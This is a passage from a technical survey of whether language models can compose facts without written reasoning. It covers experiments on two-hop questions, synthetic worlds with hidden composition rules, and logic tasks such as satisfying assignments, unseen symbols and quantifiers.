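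Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added text taught associations about particular people rather than a reusable procedure. Learning a procedure would also have saved little storage. If the statements cover all 16 questions per person, memorising everything about the exposed people takes 400,000 + 800,000 = 1.2 million entries, while composing takes 800,000, for two copies of the single-step facts. Memorising therefore takes only 1.5 times as many entries as composing, compared with about four times in the random graph of Wang, Yue and colleagues. Training was also shorter, with roughly 100 passes over the data instead of more than 1,000.

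Models failed three-step questions about every person, including the exposed people used in fine-tuning. No format contained a three-step statement, so there was no stored answer to recall.

The paper's title suggests that a model can compose facts about a person only if that person has appeared in composed text. The biographies don't contradict the finding by Zhang and colleagues and others that isolated first steps succeed in the random graph, because an unexposed person's friend is always unexposed too. Both facts are therefore isolated, and ordinary transformers also fail in that case in the random graph. Testing an isolated first step alone would require an unexposed person with an exposed friend, but the two populations are separate. Looped models can combine two isolated facts, so if exposure is necessary at all, it is necessary only for ordinary transformers. The biographies also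 show that the failure persists when the wording varies and the facts are shuffled.

### Teaching invented facts to large models

A small model trained only on biographies may lack abilities that a large model picks up from web text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) therefore fine-tuned pretrained models on invented facts. They wanted to know whether people could oversee AI systems by reading their written reasoning, which works better if models have to write out their steps. They first published the results as *The Two-Hop Curse*, a name other researchers adopted for the failure, and later revised the paper and retitled it *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* to reflect a less sweeping conclusion.

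The main experiment used 693 two-fact chains, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", in 30 wordings each. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-step question, answered both directly and step by step. The remaining 243 chains appeared only as single facts, in separate documents.

Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and could combine them step by step. When they had to answer directly, all four were at chance on the 243 chains. The two open models gave the right answer about the same probability as a randomly chosen answer from the test set. Pretraining at this scale therefore didn't help the models combine two isolated facts in a direct answer. But each chain had only one two-step question for its two facts, so training did little to favor a general procedure.

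Balesni and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked. The first trained the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, so that the model could look them up in order. If order were the only problem, the model should have answered about half of the questions correctly even without this, because their facts would have been in the right order by chance. The second remedy rewarded a middle layer for representing the bridge entity.

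Accuracy rose above chance when both facts in a chain appeared in the same training document. The researchers point out that the model may not be composing the facts, because a document that contains Russ and later Showing can teach it to link the two directly. Accuracy was also above chance when the prompt supplied the facts along with ten irrelevant chains.

### One invented fact and one natural one

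The revised conclusion rests mainly on another experiment, in which the researchers invented only the first fact. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. They used 17 sets of about 20 facts, and no training example combined two facts. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-step questions directly, far above chance.

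This fits the asymmetry in the random graph, because here the isolated fact comes first. The fact about Scala's creator probably appears in many contexts in web text, including after a description of the language rather than its name. Putting a natural fact first and an invented one second would test this explanation.

Balesni and colleagues call the result definitive evidence of two-step reasoning, since the model can't have memorised answers about people who don't exist. That rules out shortcuts learned in pretraining, but the model could still learn one during fine-tuning. Each model learned only one kind of fact about its fictional people, and the shortcut that Lin and colleagues described works best when there is only one possible first function. If fine-tuning makes the model's internal representation of the woman's name resemble that of "Scala", the model may name Scala's creator without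 looking up her favourite language. Giving each person several invented facts would make this shortcut much less useful.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, proposes that the scores are low because fine-tuning teaches a model to output the new entity, while the second lookup needs the internal state the model forms when it reads that entity's name. In related experiments, Shi taught models a changed fact about a real person, such as a new citizenship, and asked a question that depended on it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the internal state at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of" this person was no closer to the state for the new country than before. Replacing only that state with the original model's state for the new country raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. The model could therefore do the second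 lookup but lacked a usable input for it, as in the two-graph experiment of Fu and colleagues.

Shi then added a training loss that pulls the state at the end of such a phrase towards the state for the entity's name in "This is about…". Training still included no two-step questions. On a version of the benchmark with fictional people and real entities, this gave the following results:

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
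|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| With the additional loss | 49% | 41% |
| Second step alone, with the entity named | 67% | 66% |

This also suggests why Balesni and colleagues' second remedy failed. It pushed the internal state towards the token for the bridge entity, either as an output or as an input word, and Shi found that neither target worked well. Researchers have to apply the new loss to each fact, a limitation it shares with several remedies in the previous section. But in the experiments on changed facts, the models composed facts just as often when a question's description of the bridge entity had never appeared in training.

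### When a model goes through the intermediate value

With real-world facts, a model may reach a correct answer through two lookups or a direct link. Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs of both in the same models and studied what determines which one a model uses. For each task, they fitted a simple mapping from input embeddings to answer embeddings on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. If the mapping works well, the answer is nearly available from the input, so an intermediate value is less necessary.

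In Llama 3 3B, the intermediate value was harder to read on tasks where this mapping was better, and the mapping's quality accounted for about 65% of the variation in readability between tasks. Other models showed a similar relationship. Accuracy was only weakly related to how readable the intermediate value was, so computing the answer through that value was not clearly more reliable than computing it directly.

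Most individual examples clearly fit one category or the other, including nearly all of the translated antonyms and film directors' birth years described earlier. Adding 100 to a number and doubling it gave a mixture. The analysis covers only 12 tasks, and a value may still be present in the internal states even if it can't be read from them, but interventions on those states supported the readings.

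Pretraining may merge two functions into one when their combination is common or regular enough, similar to the merged tables in synthetic worlds. A model may also use the merged function and the two separate steps at once. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found two-step circuits alongside shortcuts.

### Why natural facts leave memorisation open

A model that knows both single facts may still answer the two-step question without combining them. Its web training text may contain the composed answer, or both facts may appear in one document that links the two ends of the chain, as in the same-document experiment. Even when the training text is public, a search can miss such a link because of how it is worded.

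To limit shortcuts, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, removed questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training, as well as those a model could guess. The best models still composed 80% of the facts they knew when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. An average over such questions is therefore a poor measure of composition in general, because it depends mostly on how many questions of each type a test includes.

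Another approach is to write questions too odd to have appeared in training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) links unrelated facts through numbers. For example, one could ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of gold. Gold's atomic number is 79, so the answer is the 1979 winner, Odysseas Elytis. Few texts connect gold with Elytis. Asking for his day of birth adds a third step. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

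| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model was clearly above chance on four-step questions. Missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 when answering directly, but it got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the composed questions when it could reason in writing.

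The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. The filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, but contains no intermediate results. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Gemini's results are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, and estimated a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated the scores.

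These questions make memorised answers unlikely but can't exclude every shortcut. Their facts come from a few narrow areas, such as chemical elements, American states and prizes. When Greenblatt switched to better-known facts, Opus 4's score on two-step questions rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell to 53%.

### The strongest models of 2026

By September 2026, some models could manage longer chains. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared two OpenAI models on 24 newly written prompts. One series asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the person after whom a city's airport is named, and each version describes the city less directly:

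| Description of the city | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 30% | 100% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 0% | 70% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 4% | 62% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 0% | 20% |

The first version needs about three lookups: from Belgrade to Tesla, from Tesla to the number of letters in the name, and from five to boron. Each later version adds one. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer.

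These percentages come from 20 or 50 repetitions of a single question, so they are weak evidence about other questions of the same length. A model might also guess Tesla without identifying the city, since few inventors have airports named after them. But a model that relied entirely on this guess shouldn't get worse as the description of the city gets longer, so Astra's decline suggests that it used at least part of the chain.

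Models follow a chain of facts much more easily when the facts are in the prompt. When Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 complete tables for every step and repeated the problem and tables, it answered all two- and three-step questions correctly and more than 75% of four-step questions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports 100% accuracy for Astra on a lookup task with up to ten steps, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. Smaller models struggle even with the facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, no model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing.

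Astra's improvement may be related to its architecture. It is reportedly a looped transformer, although Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, still referred to rumours about its design. Subramani suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers, which is how looped models combined isolated facts in the synthetic worlds. He says OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model rather than to looping. Comparing Astra with Sol can't settle this, because they may also differ in size and training data.

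## Worlds whose functions obey hidden rules

In a fully random world, a model that never trains on f(a) = b in any form can only guess it, because no other fact constrains f(a). Real relations are less independent. If Ines is Dana's parent, then Dana is Ines's child. Similarly, a step to the right undoes a step to the left. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) builds worlds whose functions are random except for one such rule. No training text states the rule, and the paper tests whether a model can use it to fill in withheld single-step facts.

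These worlds are called monoid worlds, after the algebraic term for things that can be combined in sequence. The objects are states, such as positions in a room, and the functions are actions that lead from each state to another. A hidden rule is an exact composition equivalence, which means that two sequences of actions lead to the same state from every starting state. Such equivalences made it hard to tell composition from reuse in tests of held-out combinations, but here the model has to discover one.

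### Two withheld facts worked out by hand

As an example of the inverse rule, let R be the function f of the four-object world, which maps a to b, b to d, d to c and c to a. Let L be the inverse of R. Suppose the training data includes L(d) = b but not R(b) = d. The rule requires R to undo L, so R(b) must be d.

The commuting rule makes the order of two actions irrelevant, so "forward, then right" ends in the same place as "right, then forward". Here F moves up and R moves right:

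```
4  5  6
1  2  3
```

The model gets only the number labels, not the grid. Suppose F(2) = 5 is missing from training. From 1, F leads to 4 and R then leads to 5. Taking R first leads to 2, and F must then lead to 5 as well.

In both examples, the rule and the training facts together determine the withheld fact. Detkov and Thomson withheld only facts determined in this way.

Small worlds can also obey rules that nobody intended. In the first example, four R's in a row lead back to the start, so L is the same as three R's. The researchers therefore checked all equations with up to eight actions on the two sides combined, and rejected any world in which an unintended one held.

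### The same paths in two formats

The models train on paths through the world that never use a withheld fact. Most experiments use paths of two actions. From c, for example, R leads to a and then to b:

```
states shown:    c R -> a     c R a R -> b
states hidden:   c R -> a     c R R   -> b
```

In both formats, the model has to output a and then b. The only difference is that the second format leaves a out of the input when the model has to output b, so the model must combine the two actions itself. This resembles a direct answer, but the model gets more help than the direct models of Pruthi and colleagues, which were trained only on final outputs. Both formats use the same test question, a single step such as "b R".

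The main worlds had 1,024 states, with 5% of the facts withheld. Detkov and Thomson trained small four-layer models for 150,000 steps, with five random seeds for each setting. They compared transformers with two recurrent networks (an LSTM and a GRU) and a state-space model. The recurrent networks and the state-space model carry information forward in a memory of fixed size.

| Rule | Equation | States shown | States hidden |
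|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | A = B | Succeeded | 100% |
| Inverse | L then R = R then L = no change | Chance | 96% on average over these three rules |
| Commuting | F then R = R then F | Chance | " |
| Composition | A then B = C | Chance | " |
| Periodic | A repeated k times = no change | Chance | Chance |

Detkov and Thomson tested the first format on the inverse rule with wider transformers, worlds of up to 8,192 states and up to 300,000 training steps. Every model fitted its training facts perfectly, but none averaged more than 0.4% accuracy on the withheld ones. Guessing by elimination would have done better, with about 2% accuracy in the main world, because L and R are one-to-one and the roughly 50 withheld facts for each action leave only about 50 possible answers. With hidden states, the largest model in the largest world reached 97%.

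### Why hiding the states might help

When the input shows every state, the latest state and action determine the next state. A table with one entry per fact then fits the training data perfectly, and nothing in training requires the entries for L and R to agree. The model could still learn that "L, then R" leads back to the start, but it could apply this by copying an earlier state from the input, which doesn't work for "b R" because there is no earlier state to copy.

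*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a related problem in a task where a model has to write out a path to a goal. During training, the model's input included the correct earlier nodes, and the model learned to follow each node to its neighbour. It then failed to learn to predict the first node, which requires looking ahead to the goal. When the researchers removed the correct nodes from the input, some models learned to predict the first node too.

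Training on paths without their intermediate objects predates today's language models. In *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space*, Guu, Miller and Liang (2015) represented each entity as a vector and each relation as an operation on vectors, such as multiplication by a matrix. A two-step query multiplies the starting entity's vector by two matrices in turn. Training on such paths reduced errors on path queries, and reduced errors on missing single facts by up to 43%. When a two-step path was a good predictor of a relation, as "parents, then location" is for place of birth, training moved the product of the path's two matrices closer to that relation's matrix.

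Something similar may happen in monoid worlds. If "L, then R" has to lead back to the start for most states, the simplest solution may be for R to act as the inverse of L everywhere. L(d) = b would then be enough to give R(b) = d. But Detkov and Thomson didn't examine what their models computed internally. This explanation also doesn't show why transformers failed on periodic rules with cycles of three, four and five steps, even when training paths had up to eight actions, long enough to contain a whole cycle.

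Gray found a comparable effect in a row of cells that are each 0 or 1, where a fixed rule computes each cell's next value from its neighbourhood. In one version, the model never trained on the outputs for eight of the rule's 32 possible neighbourhoods. A transformer that predicted four time steps, feeding its own predicted probabilities into each next step, got 96.7% of these withheld outputs right. A model that predicted one step got 63.1%, about the same as always giving the most common output. However, a single step in Gray's task doesn't contain enough information to determine the missing outputs, whereas in a monoid world the single-step facts and the rule do determine them. Both formats in the monoid world also use the same paths, so the failure with visible states can't be due to missing information.

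Even with hidden states, the models needed far more evidence than logic requires. In the composition world, Detkov and Thomson varied how many training facts for C agreed with "A, then B":

| Facts that show the rule | Accuracy on withheld facts |
|---|---|
| 31 | 2% |
| 128 | 11% |
| 256 | 24% |
| 512 | 62% |
| 922 | 93% |

Two random functions on 1,024 states have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing on any given state, so an ideal learner would be almost certain after 31 agreements out of 31. The models also took much longer to fill in withheld facts than to fit the training data, a delay similar to grokking. In the inverse world, transformers got all the training facts right after 1,200 steps but needed 16,000 to get half of the withheld ones right.

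Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, had more success training models on single facts alone. The facts came from graphs with hidden rules, such as that a father's father is a grandfather, and the models were tested on withheld facts that the rules imply. But this test was easier, because the model only had to choose among ten options. Nine were random wrong answers, and a model could rule out many of them just by learning which kinds of entity a relation leads to.

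### Treating two actions as the same

In worlds with any rule other than copy, models asked for R(b) often answered with L(b), as if the two actions were identical, although the training data contradicts this at almost every state. This mistake accounted for 64% of the errors with states shown and 36% with states hidden. With states shown, the share was 90% for LSTMs, 77% for GRUs and 58% for transformers.

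A likely cause is that training links b to L(b) but never to R(b). If the model partly adds up the scores each token gives to possible answers, like the simple model that Lin and colleagues analysed, then L(b) gets the highest score when the right answer is missing. This would also explain why the copy rule was the only rule models could learn when states were shown.

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, found a similar error in BERT, a model that fills in masked words. They trained it from scratch on invented facts governed by rules, and it completed 87% of the withheld facts for inverse relations but only 0.01% for composition. The 87% was misleading because BERT overgeneralised. From "John loves soccer", it could correctly infer that soccer thrills John, but it might also infer that John thrills soccer. When the training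 data included facts that counted against such mistakes, its score on inverse relations dropped to 17%. Overgeneralising is less likely to inflate scores in monoid worlds, because each query has exactly one right answer and the copy error gives a wrong one.

### Facts that depend on other missing facts

So far, each withheld fact followed directly from facts in the training data. Suppose that F(3) = 6 is missing from the grid as well as F(2) = 5. R leads from 2 to 3, so F(3) must equal the result of taking F and then R from 2. This requires F(2), which has to be inferred first. Proof depth is the smallest number of rounds of inference that a fact requires, where each round can use the results of earlier ones. F(2) has a proof depth of one and F(3) a proof depth of two.

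Detkov and Thomson built commuting worlds of 1,024 states in which 10% of the facts were missing, spread almost evenly over depths one to eight. They trained transformers for 1.5 million steps. With hidden states and paths of two actions, accuracy fell steeply:

| Proof depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 5 to 8 | Chance |

Mistakes at depth one can't explain most of this decline. If each round of inference worked 95% of the time, we would expect around 90% accuracy at depth two.

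Training on longer paths raised accuracy at depth two to about 92% with three actions and to 95% with four. Accuracy at greater depths also improved, but levelled off at roughly 10% with three actions and 20% with four. Some of the gain may come from additional practice, since the number of training steps stayed the same and a path of four actions has twice as many outputs to learn as a path of two.

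The models learned the facts in order of depth. With four actions per path, the models reached half of their final accuracy after 26,000 steps at depth one, 50,000 at depth two, 102,000 at depth three and 236,000 at depth four. Detkov and Thomson checked whether a model that got a deeper fact right also had the necessary earlier facts right. The model had an earlier fact wrong in only 3% of correct inferences, compared with 11% when the researchers shuffled facts of the same depth. This suggests that the deeper facts depend on the shallower ones, but only an intervention on the model could confirm it.

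### A simulated room

The same two formats can be used with images. In AI2-THOR, a simulated 3D environment, an agent moved left, right, forward and back, and a transformer learned to predict what it would see next. The inverse and commuting rules held only about 80% of the time because the agent sometimes collided with objects, so the researchers tested facts away from obstacles. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the right image a higher probability than any other image in the data set.

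| Method | Inverse | Commuting |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the pixels of the current image | 41% | 44% |
| Intermediate images shown | 50% | 51% |
| Intermediate images hidden | 83% | 93% |
| States as labels, shown | Chance | Chance |
| States as labels, hidden | 94% | 98% |

The first row shows how well visual similarity alone works, since a step to the side shifts most of the picture sideways. The models trained with visible images did only slightly better. When Detkov and Thomson removed the visual clues by replacing the images with labels, those models fell to chance, so they had probably learned little about the geometry.

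### Renamed families from Wikidata

For a test in ordinary language, Detkov and Thomson took graphs of 512 people from Wikidata and renamed the people. They then fine-tuned pretrained models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters on sentences about these people. One version of the training data named the person in the middle ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera") and the other did not ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera"). Both also included single-step facts.

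When the middle person was named, the models got about 1% of the withheld facts right for the inverse and composition rules. When the middle person was left out, accuracy was 45% for predecessors and successors, and 73% for the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. After "Ines, whose parent is", the model can predict Vera from Ines alone, as in the biographies that named the bridge entity.

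The 73% is weaker evidence than it looks because the relation names were real English words, and a pretrained model had already learned what "grandparent" meant. The training sentences could also state that Dana's parent's parent is Vera, so the model only had to link "grandparent" to "parent's parent".

To see how much this shortcut matters, the researchers removed it from an artificial composition world. For each withheld fact about C, they removed the training path from the same state through A and then B. Accuracy fell from 92% to 50%. When the states were shown, accuracy was zero with or without the shortcut. The shortcut therefore explains much of the success but not all of it, because at 50% the models must often have combined the two steps themselves and applied the rule to the result.

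Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, applied the identity examples of Lin and colleagues to inverse relations. The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" to name Bob's wife. Adding statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversed facts from near zero to 50%. An identity statement can be read as a forward and a reverse step that cancel out, like "L, then R". But their proof for a one-layer transformer assumes the model already represents a relation and its inverse as exact opposites, so it doesn't explain how a model would discover that they are.

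*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied models that learned to reverse facts by filling in masked text, and found signs that they stored the two directions separately. So a correct reversal doesn't show that a model stores each fact once and can use it in both directions.

The clearest failure was on parents and children, where neither kind of sentence led to success. Parents in the Wikidata graph had 2.5 children on average, so going from Dana to her parent Ines and then to a child may lead to Dana's brother instead of back to Dana. The training facts still imply that Dana is one of Ines's children.

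Detkov and Thomson used hidden states to test this explanation on artificial family trees. Accuracy was 99% when every parent had one child. It fell to 63% when each parent had a 10% chance of a second child, to 13% at a 50% chance, and to 3% or less at chances of 75% and above. At a 10% chance, only about 18% of children have a sibling, so the drop of 36 percentage points probably includes errors in families where the rule still holds exactly.

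### Hidden in training, written in answers

Hiding intermediate states helps here, even though writing them out helps models answer composed queries. Writing out the steps helps a model combine facts it can already recall, but R(b) is a single step, so there is no intermediate result to write. The model must have learned R(b) = d from other facts, which training with visible states never requires.

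Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) show in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* that written reasoning can help a model combine facts it learned in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and then trained it to reason in writing before answering. On deductions that combine two facts, such as "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", the model did about as well as one with all the facts in its prompt. It also did well on facts that the reasoning training hadn't covered.

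Pure reversals remained difficult. When the model had learned descriptions of fictional celebrities from their names, written reasoning didn't let it recall a name directly from a description. But it could suggest names and check what it remembered about each one. This way it did well above chance, but far worse than the model with the facts in its prompt. The equivalent for R(b) would be to try states one at a time until L leads from one of them to b.

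## Truth of propositional and quantified statements

In most of the experiments so far, the answer to a query was an object. When the answer is "true" or "false", the connectives "not", "and" and "or" act as functions too, because they take truth values and return a truth value. Nesting them adds steps, just as nesting f and g does. Take this statement about the four-object world:

```
f(a) = b  and  not (g(b) = d  or  f(c) = a)
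```

Since g(b) is c, "g(b) = d" is false, while "f(c) = a" is true. The "or" of these two statements is therefore true, and "not" makes it false. The whole statement is then false, even though "f(a) = b" is true, because "and" requires both sides to be true. A model that skipped "not", or applied it only to "g(b) = d", would answer "true".

The quantifier "every" combines the truth values for all objects like a long "and", and "some" combines them like a long "or". To check "for every x there is some y with f(y) = x", a model has to find such a y for each object. The statement is true because c works for a, a for b, d for c and b for d. Swapping the quantifiers gives "there is some y with f(y) = x for every x", which is false because f(y) is only one object. The order of quantifiers therefore matters, as does the order of functions in a composition.

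Truth values have a drawback as answers. There are only two, so a guess is right half the time, and a model can make a mistake in the middle and still give the right answer. In "A or B", an error about B does no harm if A is true. Some researchers therefore ask for a written proof, or for a satisfying assignment, which is a choice of truth values that makes a formula true. (Hahn and Goyal's propositional tasks mostly asked for an object, but there the model had to infer the formula from examples.)

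### Cues in random logic problems

Random logic problems can also give away their answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT on problems like this one:

```
Facts:  Alice is kind. Alice is tall.
Rules:  If kind and tall, then calm. If calm, then brave.
Query:  Is Alice brave?
```

Forward chaining solves every such problem by adding the conclusion of any rule whose conditions are already established, and repeating this until nothing new follows. Here it adds "calm" and then "brave", so the problem has a depth of two. The researchers first set BERT's parameters by hand so that each layer carried out one round of forward chaining. This version solved every problem up to depth ten, so BERT has enough capacity for the task.

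They then trained BERT on problems of depth zero to six, which they generated in two ways. In the rule-first method, they drew facts and rules at random and worked out what followed. In the label-first method, they chose at random which adjectives were true and then drew facts and rules consistent with that choice. Both methods can produce every possible problem, but with different probabilities.

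| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Label-first with more alternative proofs | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

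Training on both kinds seemed to solve the problem, until a small change to the label-first method brought it back.

Zhang, Li and colleagues blame statistical cues. Adding a rule can make a query provable but never unprovable, so problems with many rules are more likely to have the answer "true". In the rule-first data, "true" was clearly the more common answer in problems with more than 40 rules. The researchers could balance the data to remove this cue, but they argue that there are countless others and removing them all at once is infeasible.

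The paper concludes that BERT had not learned to reason. Its table shows that BERT had not learned forward chaining in general. But the model trained on rule-first problems still got 96% of label-first problems right at depth three, so it may have learned something close to the right procedure for short proofs.

Later studies break the link between rules and answers when they choose the query. In *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), the program generates the facts and rules and then picks a true query with probability one half. The number of rules then barely predicts the answer, because the same rules can come with either answer. Other cues can remain, such as the number of rules that have the query as their conclusion. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) goes further by balancing the data for both simple counts and features of the graph that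 the rules form. To make a provable query unprovable, its program removes facts or rules one at a time while trying to preserve the depth. The paper warns that a model might still exploit more complicated cues.

### Finding an assignment that makes a formula true

Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, asked models for a satisfying assignment (truth values that make the formula true) instead of a label. For "not a, and (b or c)", a model can answer "a false, b true", because the value of c then makes no difference. Any other satisfying assignment is also correct. The formulas have up to five variables and use "not", "and", "or", "exclusive or" (exactly one of the two is true) and "if and only if". Guessing works less often than with two labels, but on average 29% of the possible answers to a formula are still correct.

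The original version of this data also contained a cue, since the right side of a formula was usually longer than the left. A transformer trained on that version scored 94.5% on similar formulas but only 57% on their mirror images, which have the same meaning. The researchers therefore swapped the two sides at random.

The four designs compared differ only in the encoder, the part that reads the formula. Tree positions give a transformer the place of each symbol in the nested structure. A graph network follows that structure more strictly, passing information only between an operator and its immediate parts. The table shows accuracy after training on 800,000 formulas.

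| Encoder | New formulas | Longer formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary positions | 94% | 66% |
| Transformer, tree positions | 91% | 77% |
| Graph network | 87% | 72% |
| LSTM | 90% | 75% |

The 94% doesn't come from memorised answers. The ordinary transformer did no better on its training formulas, and only 56% of its assignments matched those of the program that produced the training answers.

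These new formulas contain only familiar combinations of operators. For a harder test, Langedijk and colleagues made seven training sets, each missing a different combination. Transformers lost little or no accuracy on four of the withheld combinations: "not" applied to the variable b, "and" with a negated left side, "and" applied to an "exclusive or", and "if and only if" with a negated side. They failed on the other three, in which "not" applies to an "and", an "or" or an "exclusive or".

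The training sets without these three combinations contained equivalent formulas instead, such as "not A, and not B" in place of "not (A or B)". The models therefore had the same answers to learn from, and only the form of the formulas was new in the test. Even so, no design trained without "not or" could solve "not (a or b)". The LSTM and the graph network did better than the ordinary transformer on "not and", and the LSTM did best on "not exclusive or".

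To see what went wrong, the researchers deleted the unfamiliar "not" and compared the answers. The ordinary transformer often gave the same answer with and without it, which suggests that it was ignoring the word. An unchanged answer can still be right if the "not" applies to only part of a formula, because some assignments may satisfy both versions. The researchers counted such answers as correct rather than as signs that the model had ignored it.

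The combinations differ in difficulty, which affects how much the results show about negation. Of the four ways to assign a and b, three satisfy "not (a and b)", two satisfy "not (a exclusive-or b)" and only one satisfies "not (a or b)". But a shortage of examples doesn't explain why the models succeeded on "not b" and failed on "not or". A model trained without "not b" still had examples of "not" with four other variables, and one trained without "not or" had examples with three other operators. The models seem to have treated variables as interchangeable but learned negation separately for each operator. They had fewer than two million parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

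### Symbols that never appeared in training

A model that has learned forward chaining should apply it equally well to rules about "kind" and "calm" and to rules about meaningless symbols. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues tested this in *To See the Unseen* (2026). They used problems like those of Zhang, Li and colleagues, but trained their models to write out each round of forward chaining before the answer. The models had 10 layers and were trained on 150 to 9,600 different symbols. Another 100 symbols were in the vocabulary but never appeared in training. In one test, only the query used one of these unseen symbols. In another, the query and all the facts and rules used them.

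The standard transformer did well with familiar symbols but failed with even one unseen symbol. In its written steps, it left the symbol out or replaced it with a familiar one. As a result, it mostly answered "no" to queries that were true.

Part of the reason is that training teaches a model never to output a token that never occurs in the training data. The other part is that these models use the same vector to read a token and to score it as a possible output. During training, the vectors of the unseen symbols became almost identical, so the model could hardly tell those symbols apart.

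Lazić and colleagues proved that this can happen under ordinary gradient descent. In each training step, the distance between the vectors of two unseen tokens is multiplied by at most

1 − ηλ + ηr²p,

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, r limits the length of the model's final internal state, and p is the highest probability that the model still gives either token. As the model learns not to output these tokens, p approaches zero and the distance shrinks. But in the experiments, which used a different training method, the vectors also became similar without weight decay. A likely additional cause is that training pushes all unseen tokens away from the model's internal states in much the same direction.

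The repairs address the two problems separately:

- **Copying.** An extra attention part adds the vector of an earlier token directly to the output stage, so the model can repeat a symbol it has never produced. With enough different training symbols, this was sufficient for one unseen symbol. Models trained on 600 or 2,400 symbols lost the ability again later in training, while the one with 9,600 kept it.
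- **Keeping the vectors apart.** Copying alone failed when every symbol was unseen, however many symbols the model had trained on. Models succeeded when the researchers froze all vectors at their random starting values. Resetting the vectors every 100 steps also worked, given enough different symbols or the copying part.

Models can sometimes tell symbols apart even when their vectors are similar. When the researchers stopped the resets after 10,000 steps, the vectors of the unseen symbols became similar again, but most models with the copying part still distinguished them. Freezing made small models clearly worse at predicting web text.

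This test is stricter than handling a new name in ordinary text, because such names usually consist of familiar tokens in a new order. In a small experiment with such names, models handled new ones of the usual length but did worse on names just one token longer, and some models cut off the end of the name. Real models do have unused tokens, such as the 99 in Google's Gemma 3, whose vectors are more alike than those of other tokens. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter version on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with these tokens as symbols, compared with fewer than 500 with adjectives or letters.

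### Every, some and no

The rules in these problems are about one person, so they don't need quantifiers. Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, tested "every", "some" and "no" with sets of English sentences. A model had to decide whether all the sentences in a set could be true together. These three cannot:

```
Every artist is a beekeeper.
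Every beekeeper is a dentist.
Some artist is not a dentist.
```

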